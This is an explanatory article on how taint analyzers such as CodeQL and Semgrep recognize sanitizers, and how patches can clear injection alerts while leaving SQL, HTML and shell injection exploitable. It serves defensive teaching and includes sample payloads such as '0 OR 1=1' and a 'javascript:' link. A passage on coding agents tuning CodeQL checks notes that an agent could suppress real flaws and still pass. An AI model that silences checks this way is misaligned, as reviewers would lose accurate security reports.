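# Injection fixes that silence taint analyzers without removing the vulnerability

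## What a taint analyzer reports, and two patches that clear the same alert

Injection is a class of software vulnerability in which one program inserts outside data into the text of a command and passes the result to another program, which interprets part of the data as instructions. The flaw is called SQL injection when the receiving program is a database, after SQL, the language most applications use to communicate with their databases. It is called cross-site scripting when the receiving program is a web browser, and command injection when it is an operating system's command shell.

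The cause is the same in each case. The programmer meant part of the text as a value, such as a customer's name or an item number, but the receiving program gets a single string with nothing to mark where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins. Its parser, the component that breaks a command into grammatical parts, relies only on syntax, so if the visitor's characters form valid syntax, they take effect as part of the command. An attacker can use SQL injection to read or change data in the database, and GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023), an introduction to the field from the company behind the CodeQL analyzer, adds that it can also let the attacker run code on the server.

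Searching a program's text for the names of dangerous functions also turns up comments and harmless names that contain the same letters. The early security tools ITS4, Flawfinder and RATS split the code into tokens and compared these with a list of risky functions, which eliminated the matches in comments. But they did not show whether outside data ever reached a risky call, and as GitHub points out, many such calls are safe.

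### Sources, sinks and the path between them

Taint analysis addresses that shortcoming. It is a form of static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and it tracks untrusted data from a source, the place where the data enters, such as a parameter in a web request. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input, such as running a database query. A flow is a path that data takes from a source to a sink, and the analyzer issues an alert for a flow it classifies as unsafe.

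Along the flow, the program may call a sanitizer, a function meant to make data safe for a sink. A sanitizer is recognized if the analyzer counts it as one, and adequate if it makes the data safe at the sink the data reaches. Neither property implies the other, and most of the difficulty with vanished alerts comes from assuming that a recognized sanitizer is adequate.

The analyzer works on a graph of the program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes the graph CodeQL uses. Its nodes stand for the parts of a program that carry a value at run time, such as variables and expressions, and an edge means that data may pass from one node to the next. Ordinary data-flow analysis has edges only for steps that preserve the value. In `y = x + 1`, it follows `x` only as far as the addition, because `y` holds a different number. Taint tracking adds edges for derived values, so `y` counts as tainted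 whenever `x` does. Without these edges, the analysis would be of little use against injection, because an injected command is typically a new string that the program has assembled from older ones.

The analyzer therefore reports an alert if it finds an unbroken path from a source to a sink in the graph, and otherwise reports nothing. The graph is only a model of the program, and GitHub lists several reasons why nobody can compute it exactly, including library functions whose source code is unavailable and behavior determined only at run time.

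In this model, recognized sanitizers are barriers, points in the code where the analyzer stops following tainted data because it treats the data as safe. Some sanitizing code checks the data without changing it. Analyzers represent such a check as a barrier guard, which returns true or false, and stop tracking on the branch where the data is assumed safe. Tools differ in how they decide what counts as a barrier, but a barrier always cuts the path in the graph.

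### One handler, two patches

Suppose that a web shop has a page showing the name of an item. The handler, the piece of code that answers the request, takes the item's number from the web address and adds it to the end of a query. In the language PHP, with its mysqli library for MySQL databases, it might look like this:

```php
$id = $_GET['id'];
$result = $mysqli->query("SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = " . $id);
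```

The analyzer lists `$_GET['id']` as a source. One edge leads from there to the variable `$id`, another to the string built with the dot operator, and a third to the argument of `query`, which is listed as a SQL sink. Because this path connects a source to a sink, the analyzer reports it. According to GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI*, a CodeQL alert for SQL injection marks where tainted data enters the query and includes one or more paths by which the data may get there. Semgrep, an analyzer whose users describe sources and sinks as code patterns, shows only one path even when several lead to the same sink, so a developer who fixes that path may find the alert still there, now showing a different path.

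In this case the alert is right. A visitor who asks for item 7 gets one name. A visitor who sends `0 OR 1=1` in place of the number causes the handler to build the following query:

```sql
SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = 0 OR 1=1
```

The database parses this as a condition with two alternatives. The second, that one equals one, is true for every row, so the database returns every name. MySQL's *Client Programming Security Guidelines* use almost the same example and call it a common mistake to protect only text values and forget numbers. They also warn that public data, such as the item names here, needs protection, because an attacker can use up the server's resources with queries that return whole tables. An attacker could also use the same flaw to make longer additions to the query, including ones that read from other tables.

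A developer who sees the alert might write patch A, which passes the parameter through a function that escapes quotation marks:

```php
$id = $mysqli->real_escape_string($_GET['id']);
$result = $mysqli->query("SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = " . $id);
```

Another developer might write patch B, which binds the parameter to a placeholder in the query:

```php
$stmt = $mysqli->prepare("SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = ?");
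$stmt->bind_param("s", $_GET['id']);
$stmt->execute();
```

Three inputs are enough to tell the patches apart.

| Input | Original handler | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | name of item 7 | name of item 7 | name of item 7 |
| `0 OR 1=1` | every name | every name | name of item 0, if there is one |
| `7'` | syntax error | syntax error | at most one name |

Patch B works because the database parses the statement before any value arrives. The question mark reserves a place for one value, and the visitor's input can only fill that place. The database receives `OR 1=1` as text inside the value and doesn't parse it as SQL. To make the comparison, MySQL converts the text to a number by using the number at the start and ignoring the rest, so it looks for item 0.

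Patch A doesn't stop the attack, although the escaping function works as intended. PHP's manual page, *mysqli::real_escape_string*, describes the function as creating a legal SQL string. The function puts a backslash before quotation marks and rewrites a few other special characters. This protects input placed between quotation marks, because an apostrophe, whether in O'Brien or in an attack, no longer ends the string early. But `0 OR 1=1` contains only digits, letters, spaces and an equals sign, so the function returns it unchanged and the database receives the same query as before the patch. The patch changes only the third input in the table, where it replaces one syntax error with another.

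Whether escaping prevents injection depends on the sink context, the syntactic position in which the data lands. The handler places the value where SQL expects a bare number, with no quotation marks around it, so the attacker does not need to break out of a string. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data in SQL query*, the help page for CodeQL's SQL injection check in C and C++, recommends escaping, and its example of good code is sound because the escaped value sits between quotation marks. Patch A would also be sound if it put quotation marks around the value. MySQL suggests doing this for numeric constants. Anything extra that the visitor types then becomes part of the string, and the escaping function keeps the visitor from closing it.

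People were making this mistake long before language models wrote patches. A user once filed a bug report with PHP about a login query that took a user name, a password and a numeric id, all escaped with an older version of the same function. The query had quotation marks around the name and password but not the id, so escaping protected the first two values but not the third. The user wanted the manual to warn newcomers. WordPress, the publishing system, does warn that its own escaping function, *esc_sql()*, protects only values within quotes and leaves unquoted numbers exposed. A proposal to the PHP project would give mysqli a function that escapes the value and also adds the quotation marks, so that programmers cannot forget them.

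### Why both patches can clear the alert

Patch B removes the path because the text that goes to the parser is now a constant. The visitor's data goes to `bind_param`, which is not a sink for SQL injection. GitHub's corresponding help page for Go, *Database query built from user-controlled sources*, recommends this method over joining strings.

With patch A, the data still reaches the query, but the analyzer may stop tracking it at the escaping function. According to GitHub, many tools normally end the flow and report nothing once a step sanitizes the data. Its example of such a step is Python's `MySQLdb.escape_string()`. A Semgrep rule treats any expression that matches its sanitizer pattern as sanitized, whether or not the value is in quotation marks.

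GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes a barrier as marking a function whose output counts as safe for a particular type of vulnerability, such as SQL injection. Each type covers many sink contexts, including quoted strings and bare numbers in SQL conditions. The escaping function protects quoted strings but not the bare number in the shop's handler, so an analyzer that records the function as safe for SQL injection is wrong about that handler.

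Some analyzers do check the context. The documentation of Psalm, a PHP analyzer, once listed an escaped but unquoted id among the method's limitations, as an error that developers had to avoid themselves. Psalm's *Security Analysis*, a later version of that documentation, shows the same construction triggering an alert and comments that `1 OR 1=1` needs no quotes. Psalm now examines the text before the value in the same expression, so it would probably still report the alert for patch A. However, the documentation says that where Psalm cannot see the quotation marks around an escaped value, it accepts the escape as sufficient. Whether patch A clears the alert thus depends on the analyzer, its version and how the program assembles its query, none of which affects whether the patch stops the attack.

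A silencing patch is an edit that stops the analyzer from reporting the flow but leaves the vulnerability in place. The term applies regardless of intent, and whoever wrote patch A most likely believed it worked.

### What an alert's disappearance may mean

According to GitHub, when a developer adds a commit to a proposed change, the service scans the code again and closes the alert if the changes fix the problem. Patch B closes the alert this way. But a closed alert does not necessarily mean the problem is fixed. It is easy to assume so, especially since GitHub names only two ways to close an alert, fixing the code or dismissing the alert. Patch A does neither, but it closes the alert whenever the analyzer recognizes the escaping function and ignores the context.

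The shop's ordinary tests would not distinguish the two patches, because a request for item 7 returns the same name under either one. For its first system of machine-written fixes, GitHub counted a fix as successful only if it removed the alert, raised no new one, contained no syntax errors and left the project's test results unchanged. Patch A could meet all four conditions. What, then, can a developer, a reviewer or an automated repair system infer when an alert disappears?

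Whether a patch fixed the vulnerability depends on why the alert disappeared, and a clean scan looks the same for every cause. The patch may have removed the flaw. The analyzer may have recognized a barrier, adequate or not. It may also have lost track of the data flow. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) reports this happening when ordinary-looking rewrites passed the data through library calls that the analyzer models incompletely. Someone may have suppressed the alert with a comment in the code or a setting that excludes the file. Finally, the edit may have deleted or disabled the feature along with its flaw.

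Occasionally an alert closes even though nobody has changed the program. CodeQL 2.26.4 changed where it reports certain flows in Rust code, and GitHub (2026) warned users that some existing alerts would close and reappear as new ones.

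## How analyzers decide that a function sanitizes

An analyzer usually recognizes a sanitizer by its name, the type of its result or the shape of the surrounding code. Someone wrote a rule beforehand that marks certain calls as making data safe. When a call matches the rule, the analyzer puts a barrier there without examining what the function does to the data. It can skip that examination because its search for flows doesn't use the information.

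### The search for a path

A CodeQL check for injection consists mainly of definitions. As GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript* explains to people who write their own checks, the author specifies which nodes of the data-flow graph are sources and which are sinks, and may add barriers and extra edges. A general solver then looks for flows. Without its optimizations, the procedure comes down to five steps:

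1. Build the data-flow graph, including the edges for values derived from other values.
2. Mark the sources and the sinks.
3. Delete every node that is a barrier, along with the edges into and out of it.
4. Taint the sources, then taint every node that has an edge from a tainted node, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. Report each sink that has become tainted.

In the shop's original handler, taint spreads to the argument of `query`, so step 5 produces an alert. Patch A inserts another node, the result of `real_escape_string`, between the request parameter and `$id`. If that node is a barrier, step 3 deletes it. This leaves no path from the parameter to the query, so the analyzer produces no alert.

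According to GitHub's reference entry for barrier definitions, *Predicate signature Configs::StateConfigSig::isBarrier*, a barrier "completely removes node from the data flow graph".

The whole procedure amounts to a reachability condition. Let *E* be the set of edges in the graph, *S* the sources, *T* the sinks and *B* the barriers. For a source *s* in *S* and a sink *t* in *T*:

> The analyzer reports a flow from *s* to *t* if and only if there is a path from *s* to *t* along edges in *E* that contains no node in *B*.

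Production analyzers refine this condition, for instance by discarding paths that enter a function from one call and return to a different one. These refinements only affect which paths count as possible. The condition still depends on whether the sanitizer's call is in *B*, which someone decided before the search began, and not on what the sanitizer does.

GitHub's tutorial contains an example that makes this easy to see. A program reads whatever file the user names on the command line. To restrict it, a developer writes a function `checkPath`, which converts the file path to absolute form and aborts the program if the path lies outside the current directory. The author of the check then defines a barrier as any call to a function named `checkPath`, and the alert disappears. Now suppose that a later edit reduces the function to this:

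```javascript
function checkPath(p) {
  return p;
}
```

The program can again read any file, but the analyzer doesn't raise the alert again. It can follow the data through the new function body, but the data must return to the caller through the result of the call, and the barrier deletes the node for that result.

Barrier guards work slightly differently. In a second version of the example, `checkPath` returns true or false, and the caller stops if the answer is false. The program goes on using the original variable `p`, so deleting the call's result would not interrupt the flow. Instead, the analyzer deletes the later uses of `p` that execution can reach only if the check returned true. A CodeQL model of a guard must therefore record which return value means "safe", because the wrong value would put the barrier on the wrong branch. GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* gives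 the example of a function `is_safe` with the accepting value `true`; a function called `is_malicious` would need `false`.

Some checks return nothing and halt the program on bad input. For these, Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* describes how a rule can declare that a call such as `check_if_safe(x)` sanitizes `x` by side effect. Semgrep then treats every later use of `x` as safe until the program assigns it new tainted data. The option is meant for code where the call guarantees a safe value, but the person writing the rule has to make sure that it does.

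### How a call becomes a barrier

The most direct method is a list of known functions. CodeQL's list for C and C++ includes the MySQL escaping function, in this row:

```yaml
["", "", False, "mysql_real_escape_string", "", "", "Argument[*1]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The row identifies the function by name. `Argument[*1]` refers to the memory where the function writes the escaped text (arguments are numbered from zero, so this is the second), and `sql-injection` is the type of vulnerability for which that text counts as safe. The last entry records where the row came from. In the program that GitHub uses to illustrate the row, the query has quotation marks around the escaped name, so the recognized sanitizer is also adequate. The row has no field for quotation marks, so it also applies to a program that leaves them out, which is the mistake in patch A. Users can add rows of the same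 form for their own functions.

No list can contain every helper function that programmers write, so analyzers also go by function names. CodeQL's Go library treats a call to a function named `isLocalUrl`, `isValidRedirect` "or similar" as a barrier guard for untrusted web addresses, according to GitHub's *Module RedirectCheckBarrierGuard*. The JavaScript library has a comparable rule for text that a program builds into a regular expression, a pattern for matching strings. According to GitHub's *Module RegExpInjection*, it accepts any function "whose name suggests" that it neutralizes the characters with a special meaning in such patterns. Names are decent evidence, because programmers rarely call a function `isValidRedirect` unless they mean it to validate redirects. But a name shows only what the programmer intended, and the function may still be faulty. The rule can also overlook a sound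 validator with an uninformative name like `check2`.

In Semgrep, whoever writes a rule chooses the sanitizer names by supplying a code pattern such as `sanitize(...)`. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* states the effect of every such pattern: "Any subexpression that is matched by this pattern is regarded as sanitized." In `sanitize(sink("taint"))`, the dangerous operation runs first and the sanitizer receives only its result. By default Semgrep still reports nothing, because the pattern matches the whole expression and everything inside it counts as sanitized. Setting `exact: true` restores the alert. The overview notes that the distinction makes no difference for many rules, since sinks seldom occur inside a sanitizer's arguments, but a reviewer who maintains such rules may still want to state the setting explicitly.

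Conversion to a number is a much safer basis for a barrier. CodeQL's Java library treats values of simple types, such as integers, as unlikely to carry taint, according to GitHub's *Module Sanitizers*. The programming language supports this assumption. However the conversion works, an integer variable can hold only an integer, so it can't contain `OR 1=1`. Converting the shop's id to an integer before building the query would be both an adequate fix and a recognized one. Semgrep can also treat such values as safe, but only if the rule's author turns the option on and Semgrep can infer the type. Inferring the type is harder in Python, where type annotations are often missing and the plus sign both adds numbers and joins strings.

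Whether a number is safe depends on the vulnerability. An attacker who can choose a very large integer may be able to make a calculation overflow, so a check for unsafe arithmetic can't treat a value as safe just because it is a number.

Barrier guards vary more in quality. An allow-list check accepts an input only if it equals one of a fixed set of strings, so an accepted input is safe if those strings are. CodeQL's JavaScript library recognizes several forms of this check. It also recognizes regular-expression tests, and GitHub's *Module TaintTracking* describes such a test as "considered to be a sanitizer for all configurations", meaning for every taint-tracking check.

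A regular expression can be as strict as an allow-list or can permit almost anything. For the shop's id, `^[0-9]+$` accepts only strings made entirely of digits. Without the anchors `^` and `$`, which tie the pattern to the beginning and end of the input, `[0-9]+` accepts any string that contains a digit, including `0 OR 1=1`. An analyzer that accepts every regular-expression test as a guard stops tracking the input after either one. CodeQL's Go library has a rule of this kind for web addresses, and GitHub's *Predicate regexpFunctionChecksExpr* notes that "we do not attempt to reason about the correctness of the regexp".

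The Go library applies the same policy to cross-site scripting, where a barrier can be a call to an escaping function or a regular-expression replacement that involves a character with special meaning in HTML. GitHub's *Class SharedXss::MetacharEscapeSanitizer*, which documents version 4.3.0 of the library, explains that the checks do not consider whether sanitizers are correct or complete, "so any such call stops taint propagation". The JavaScript counterpart, in GitHub's *Class Shared::MetacharEscapeSanitizer*, is a replacement of all occurrences that involves `<`, `'` or `"`, so as described, a replacement that handles only one of the three would qualify.

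CodeQL does examine some sanitizing code, in separate checks. One of them, documented in GitHub's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding*, looks for common errors in hand-written escaping. A frequent one is giving JavaScript's `replace` method a plain string to search for, which changes only the first occurrence. GitHub's *Missing regular expression anchor* covers patterns like the unanchored one above. A faulty patch might therefore clear the injection alert and trigger one of these instead, which is a good reason to read new alerts along with the old one. But these checks look for familiar mistakes and would not flag patch A, where the escaping function is correct and the error is in the query around it.

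### One kind of taint or several

So far a value has been either tainted or not, which an analyzer can record in a single bit. This is too coarse for a program with several kinds of sink. PHP's `htmlspecialchars` makes text safe to place in a web page by rewriting characters such as `<`. If a developer applied it to the shop's id, it would return `0 OR 1=1` unchanged, since the input contains none of those characters. A single-bit analyzer that recognizes the function as a sanitizer would still mark the result clean and miss the SQL injection.

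Labeled taint avoids this error by tracking each type of vulnerability separately. In the reachability condition, each type *k* has its own sinks *T*ₖ and barriers *B*ₖ, and the analyzer reports a flow of type *k* if some path to a sink in *T*ₖ avoids *B*ₖ. The HTML escaper is a barrier for cross-site scripting but not for SQL injection, so the analyzer still reports a path that goes through it to a database query.

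CodeQL runs a separate check for each type of vulnerability. The `sql-injection` entry in the row for MySQL's escaping function determines which checks use that barrier. In Python, the code-injection check likewise picks up declared sanitizers of the kind `code-injection`, as GitHub's *Class CodeInjection::SanitizerFromModel* specifies. Semgrep separates types in a similar way, since each rule has its own sinks and sanitizer patterns. A rule can also define explicit labels and combine them into conditions such as `LABEL1 and not LABEL2`.

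The separation is incomplete because some guards in CodeQL's JavaScript library, documented in GitHub's *Class TaintTracking::AdditionalBarrierGuard*, apply to every taint-tracking check. For these guards, the analysis treats a value as either tainted or safe, whatever the sink. This is reasonable for an allow-list of harmless constants, which are usually safe at any sink. It is much less reasonable for a regular-expression test, because a pattern that keeps HTML tags out of a comment may do nothing to protect a database query.

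The following table shows what an analyzer would report for four versions of the shop's handler, assuming it recognizes all the functions in the table and doesn't look at the text around the value.

| Treatment of the id | Single bit | Labeled taint | Stops `0 OR 1=1`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `htmlspecialchars`, no quotation marks | no alert | alert | no |
| `real_escape_string`, no quotation marks | no alert | no alert | no |
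| `real_escape_string`, quotation marks in the query | no alert | no alert | yes |
| conversion to an integer, no quotation marks | no alert | no alert | yes |

Labels correct the error in the first row but not the one in the second, where the function has the right vulnerability type (SQL injection) and only the sink context is wrong.

Analyzers could divide the label further, with one kind of taint for quoted SQL strings and another for bare numbers, but they would then need to know how the query uses each value. The sink, a call to `query`, receives one finished string, and the same call may run queries with quoted or unquoted values. The context depends on the text that the program joined to the value earlier. An analyzer would have to reconstruct that text and parse it as SQL up to the point where the value begins. Psalm does a small version of this within a single expression. If a program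 assembles its query across several functions, or adds conditions in a loop, the reconstruction becomes a substantial analysis in its own right.

### Why designers accept unverified barriers

A more ambitious analyzer would try to prove each sanitizer adequate, meaning that for every string an attacker could send, the function's output stays a single value in the sink context where it lands. No algorithm can do this for arbitrary functions. By Rice's theorem, a property of what programs compute is undecidable in general unless all programs have it or none do. Adequacy is not an exception, because for the shop's unquoted id, a function that always returns `0` is adequate and a function that returns its input is not.

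The theorem does not rule out methods for restricted cases. Many real sanitizers are short sequences of character replacements, for which an exact answer is often possible. But an analyzer would have to find that answer for every candidate function and every context, in programs where tracing the data already takes a lot of computation. According to GitHub, computing all the flows through an entire program is generally not feasible, so CodeQL searches only between the sources and sinks that a check specifies. Cao and colleagues describe a similar compromise for library code, where analyzers rely on hand-written models and deliberately give up some completeness for precision and speed.

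Without barriers, an analyzer would flag correct code. Semgrep's default behavior has a similar effect. When a function's definition isn't available, Semgrep treats the output as tainted if the input is tainted. The developer therefore gets an alert even if the function is an adequate sanitizer, and Semgrep acknowledges that this sometimes causes a lot of noise. The rule's author can reverse the default so that these functions count as safe unless the author specifies otherwise. This removes the noise, but the analyzer then also misses any real tainted flow through those functions.

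The reachability condition shows why the two kinds of error are linked. Adding a node to *B* can remove paths but never create one, so each new barrier either shrinks the set of alerts or leaves it unchanged. If the sanitizer is adequate wherever the program uses it, the alerts that disappear were false alarms. Otherwise some of them were real, and the analyzer's output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

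In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) studied why CodeQL raises false alarms. They ran it on 167 vulnerable versions of Java software from 110 projects, took the ten checks that produced the most false alarms, and read the code around 50 randomly chosen paths or code locations reported by each. In 183 of the 500 cases (36.6 percent), the main reason for the false alarm was that CodeQL had missed a constraint or some sanitization, and no other group of causes was larger.

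One of these cases comes from Apache Jena, a database project. CodeQL reported that a name taken from a web request could reach a command that deletes a directory and everything in it. Before deleting anything, however, the program checks that the name belongs to a registered dataset, looks for it under the configured database directory, and checks that the result exists and isn't a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). A general list of sanitizers is unlikely to include this protection, because it combines several steps, one of which uses a registry that exists only in this project.

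The 36.6 percent figure covers more than sanitizers. It also includes cases where the request only influenced which branch the program took, and cases where a number could never grow large enough to cause trouble. Three of the ten checks together account for 119 such cases. That leaves at most 64 for explicit validation or sanitization, about one in eight of the whole sample. These were concentrated in the checks for unsafe file paths and unsafe arithmetic, where they explained about half of the false alarms. In the SQL check, half of the false alarms came from code that never runs in production, such as tests.

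The percentage also doesn't describe the alerts a developer would typically see. Sajadi and colleagues sampled the ten checks equally, but one of them, for user input in log files, produced about 60 percent of all the false alarms. The study is good evidence that missed protection is a recurring problem, but it doesn't establish that recognizing sanitizers better would remove a third of CodeQL's false alarms.

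Sajadi and colleagues then measured whether suppressing false alarms also hid real vulnerabilities. They added conditions to the checks to suppress the patterns they had found, and tried to keep the conditions conservative. For cross-site scripting, for example, one condition suppressed an alert only if the data passed through a known escaping function or a page-rendering system. The new conditions eliminated 409 of the 500 false alarms, but also 7 of the 56 reported paths that belonged to known vulnerabilities. Some of the seven disappeared because conditions for recognizing validation and trusted data matched vulnerable code.

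The 56 paths came from only seven vulnerabilities, so the loss of one in eight could easily be different in other software. The analyzer also missed most of the relevant vulnerabilities before anyone added a condition. The ten checks were relevant to 81 known vulnerabilities in the collection and detected just those seven. The study doesn't break down the causes of the 74 misses, and unverified barriers may have had little to do with them.

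The new conditions were also much less effective on code the researchers hadn't read. The condition for validation and sanitization removed 61 of its 64 targets in the sample, but only 1.6 percent of the results it applied to in the full collection. It relied partly on the names of functions the researchers had reviewed, and other projects use different functions.

To test whether adapting such conditions could be automated, Sajadi and colleagues gave 50 new false alarms to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents had to modify the check so that it no longer raised the false alarm but still caught every known vulnerability. They succeeded on 56 and 62 percent of the tasks when given the researchers' conditions as templates, and on 28 percent each without them. The second requirement was a fairly weak safeguard, since an agent could suppress any real flaw outside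 the 56 paths on record and still pass.

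## Why a recognized sanitizer can fail at its sink

A sanitizer is adequate if it keeps every input inside one literal, a piece of text that stands for a value, such as a number or the contents of a quoted string. Whether it does so depends on what it returns, the text the program puts around the result, and the parser that reads the finished query, page or command. Even a full proof about the function alone therefore can't show whether the sanitizer is adequate.

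### One input, one node

The test is a strict version of a definition by Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, the first formal one for such attacks. They started from the observation that an attack must change the structure that the programmer intended for the query. A parse tree, a diagram of a command's grammatical parts, makes this structure visible. For the shop's query and a visitor who asks for item 7, the condition after `WHERE` has this tree, with an asterisk on the text that came from the visitor:

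```text
condition
├── column   id
├── =
└── number   7 *
```

If the visitor sends `0 OR 1=1`, the tree looks different:

```text
condition
├── condition
│   ├── column   id
│   ├── =
│   └── number   0 *
├── OR *
└── condition
    ├── number   1 *
    ├── = *
    └── number   1 *
```

In the first tree, one node covers only the visitor's input. The second tree has no such node, because the only node that covers all of `0 OR 1=1` is the root, which also covers the programmer's `id =`.

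Su and Wassermann let the programmer choose a set *U* of grammatical categories that an input may take, for instance numbers and the contents of strings. A query is then an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

1. The whole query has a valid parse tree.
2. At least one input, after the program has filtered it, appears in the query but is not exactly the text beneath a single node whose category is in *U*.

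Adequacy follows if *U* contains only literals and the definition has to hold for all inputs. Let *f* be the sanitizer, and let *a* and *b* be the fixed text before and after the value:

> *f* is adequate between *a* and *b* if, for every input *x* for which *a f(x) b* parses, one literal in the parse tree consists of exactly *f(x)*.

The escaping function in patch A fails when *a* ends with `id = ` and *b* is empty. It passes when *a* ends with a quotation mark and *b* begins with one, because the text between the quotation marks is its own node.

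The first condition means that a query with a syntax error doesn't count as an attack, and some of the harmless inputs below cause only such an error. A reviewer should still take the error seriously, because an input that breaks the query has usually left its literal already, and a longer input may complete the syntax.

The definition also explains why searching the input for dangerous words is a poor test. `DROP TABLE employee` can be a destructive command or a harmless product name, depending on where it appears in the query, and only the parse tree of the whole query distinguishes the two.

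To test the definition, Su and Wassermann built SQLCHECK, a program that marks the beginning and end of every input and then parses the finished query with a grammar that permits the marks only around categories in *U*. They ran it on five web applications, each in a PHP and a Java version, using requests compiled by another research group. It let through all 7,648 legitimate requests and blocked all 36,848 attacks. However, the two versions of each application received the same requests, so only about half of the requests were distinct, and nobody had written the attacks specifically to defeat SQLCHECK.

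Su and Wassermann point out limits to their definition of injection. It assumes the programmer's own text is correct, so it doesn't cover a program that deletes the wrong table on its own. It can also be too strict. If a program adds the input directly after a column name, as in `WHERE col ` followed by `> 5`, a typical grammar has no single node for the operator and the number together, so every working query counts as an attack. Su and Wassermann had never seen a program for which no input would be permitted, but they knew of some that need a looser policy, such as the bug tracker Bugzilla, which stores whole search conditions and inserts them into later queries. The one-literal test fits the more common case where the programmer meant to insert a value.

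### Escaped text in the position of a name

In patch A, quotation marks around the value would have been enough. (Su and Wassermann's own example is the same mistake, with a numeric credit card type in place of the item number.) Quotation marks don't help when the query needs a name, such as that of a table or a column. Suppose the shop lets visitors choose how to sort its items:

```php
$sort = $mysqli->real_escape_string($_GET['sort']);
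$result = $mysqli->query("SELECT name FROM items ORDER BY " . $sort);
```

The page lets visitors sort by `name` or `price`. A visitor who edits the web address to send `price, name` gets a list sorted by price, with items of the same price sorted by name. This is harmless, but the visitor has supplied two columns where the programmer intended one. The escaping function doesn't change commas, and an attacker could supply a longer expression in the same way.

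With quotation marks, the query would contain `ORDER BY 'price'`. The database would then sort by the word "price", which is the same for every row, so the list would come back unsorted. A placeholder has the same effect because it can only hold a value, not a column name. Patch B, which correctly fixes the item number, therefore breaks the feature here, and a developer who notices this may well go back to escaping. An allow-list of columns works because the program inserts its own copy of the name from the list.

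If the program can't list the names in advance, it needs a function that quotes names. PostgreSQL's client library has separate functions for quoting names (`PQescapeIdentifier`) and values (`PQescapeLiteral`). An analyzer that records only that both are safe for SQL injection will accept either one in either position.

PostgreSQL's developers overlooked such a position in their own code. The command `ALTER SUBSCRIPTION ... REFRESH PUBLICATION` updates a receiving server's information about which tables to copy from a sending server. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* for version 18.4, the command inserted table names into SQL without quoting them. PostgreSQL's advisory, *CVE-2026-6638* (2026), explains that a user with permission to create tables on the receiving server could run arbitrary SQL on the sending one with the subscription's credentials. The project rated the severity at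 3.7 out of 10 and published the fix in May 2026. The quoting was missing rather than wrong, but the case shows that an attacker may control a table name, which few programmers would list as untrusted input.

### A second parser behind the first

A value can stay inside its literal and still do damage if the receiving program passes the literal on to another parser. In this example, a page links to an address that a visitor has entered:

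```php
$url = htmlspecialchars($_GET['homepage']);
echo '<a href="' . $url . '">Homepage</a>';
```

The sanitizer escapes quotation marks and angle brackets, so no input can break out of the link's quoted attribute. The HTML parser treats `javascript:alert(1)` as an ordinary attribute value, just like `https://example.com`. But when a user clicks the link, the browser parses that value again as a URL. The part before the colon is the scheme, and the `javascript` scheme makes the browser run the rest as code. This input only opens a box containing the number 1, but other code could do anything the user can do on the site.

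The HTML escaping is correct and the page still needs it, but the program doesn't first check that the address uses the `http` or `https` scheme. Labeled taint wouldn't expose the missing check, because the escaping function is labeled for the right vulnerability type, cross-site scripting, but protects against only part of it.

Command shells have a similar problem. The next handler uses `grep`, a program that prints the lines of a file in which a search term occurs:

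```php
$term = escapeshellarg($_GET['q']);
$lines = shell_exec("grep " . $term . " items.txt");
```

`escapeshellarg` wraps the term in single quotation marks and escapes any inside it. The shell then treats special characters, such as the semicolon that separates commands, as ordinary text. A search for `lamp; date` looks for that phrase and doesn't run `date`.

Now suppose a visitor searches for `--version`. The shell parses the quoted term as a single word, removes the quotation marks and passes the word to `grep` as an argument. But `grep` also parses its arguments, and it treats a word that begins with a dash as an option, so it prints its version number without searching the file. The same mistake can be serious with programs that have options to write to a file or start another program.

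Quoting can't fix this, because the shell removes the quotation marks before it starts `grep`. Starting `grep` directly with a list of arguments and no shell doesn't help either, although developers often recommend this against command injection and it makes quoting unnecessary. The usual fix is to put `--` before the term, because many programs, by convention, treat everything after the two dashes as data.

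In both examples, the adequacy test gives the right answer only if the reviewer applies it to every parser the value reaches. The link's value reaches the HTML parser and then the URL parser, and the search value reaches the shell and then one specific program's argument parser. An analyzer's list of sinks typically covers only the first parser in each case.

### Incomplete replacement and late decoding

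Hand-written sanitizers often fail in the code of the function itself. In standard SQL, two apostrophes in a row inside a string stand for one apostrophe, so a developer might write this in JavaScript:

```javascript
const safe = name.replace("'", "''");
const query = "SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" + safe + "'";
```

The developer tests it with `O'Brien` and gets the right result. But `replace` with a plain string changes only the first match, so for an item called `Rock 'n' Roll`, the query ends like this:

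```sql
WHERE name = 'Rock ''n' Roll'
```

The string now ends after the letter n, leaving the word `Roll` outside it, and the database reports a syntax error. Replacing every apostrophe would be enough in a database that treats the backslash as an ordinary character inside strings. MySQL uses it as an escape character by default, so the function would also need to handle backslashes there.

Incomplete replacement occurs in practice. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber et al., 2022) describes a function on a popular website that removed quotation marks, angle brackets and the hash sign in four consecutive calls, each of which removed only the first match. The paper also describes a function that deleted two kinds of forbidden text in the wrong order. Deleting the second kind could join the fragments on either side of it into text that the first step would have caught. Swapping the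 two steps would have fixed the function.

A correct sanitizer can also come too early. Web browsers encode special characters in addresses as a percent sign and a number, with `%27` for the apostrophe. PHP decodes request parameters automatically, but a developer who doesn't know this, or who expects data that someone has encoded twice, may decode them again:

```php
$name = $mysqli->real_escape_string($_GET['name']);
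$name = urldecode($name);
$result = $mysqli->query("SELECT id FROM items WHERE name = '" . $name . "'");
```

If the parameter is `O%27Brien` after PHP's own decoding, it contains no apostrophe, so the escaping function returns it unchanged. The second line then turns it into `O'Brien`, and the apostrophe ends the string in the query. The code would be safe if the first two lines were swapped.

If the analyzer treats the escaping function as a barrier, it stops tracking taint before the value reaches `urldecode`, so it misses the mistake of decoding after escaping. To catch it, the analyzer would have to model decoding as an operation that can make a safe value unsafe again. A reviewer can more simply check that escaping is the last operation on a value before the program inserts it.

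### Bytes that two programs read differently

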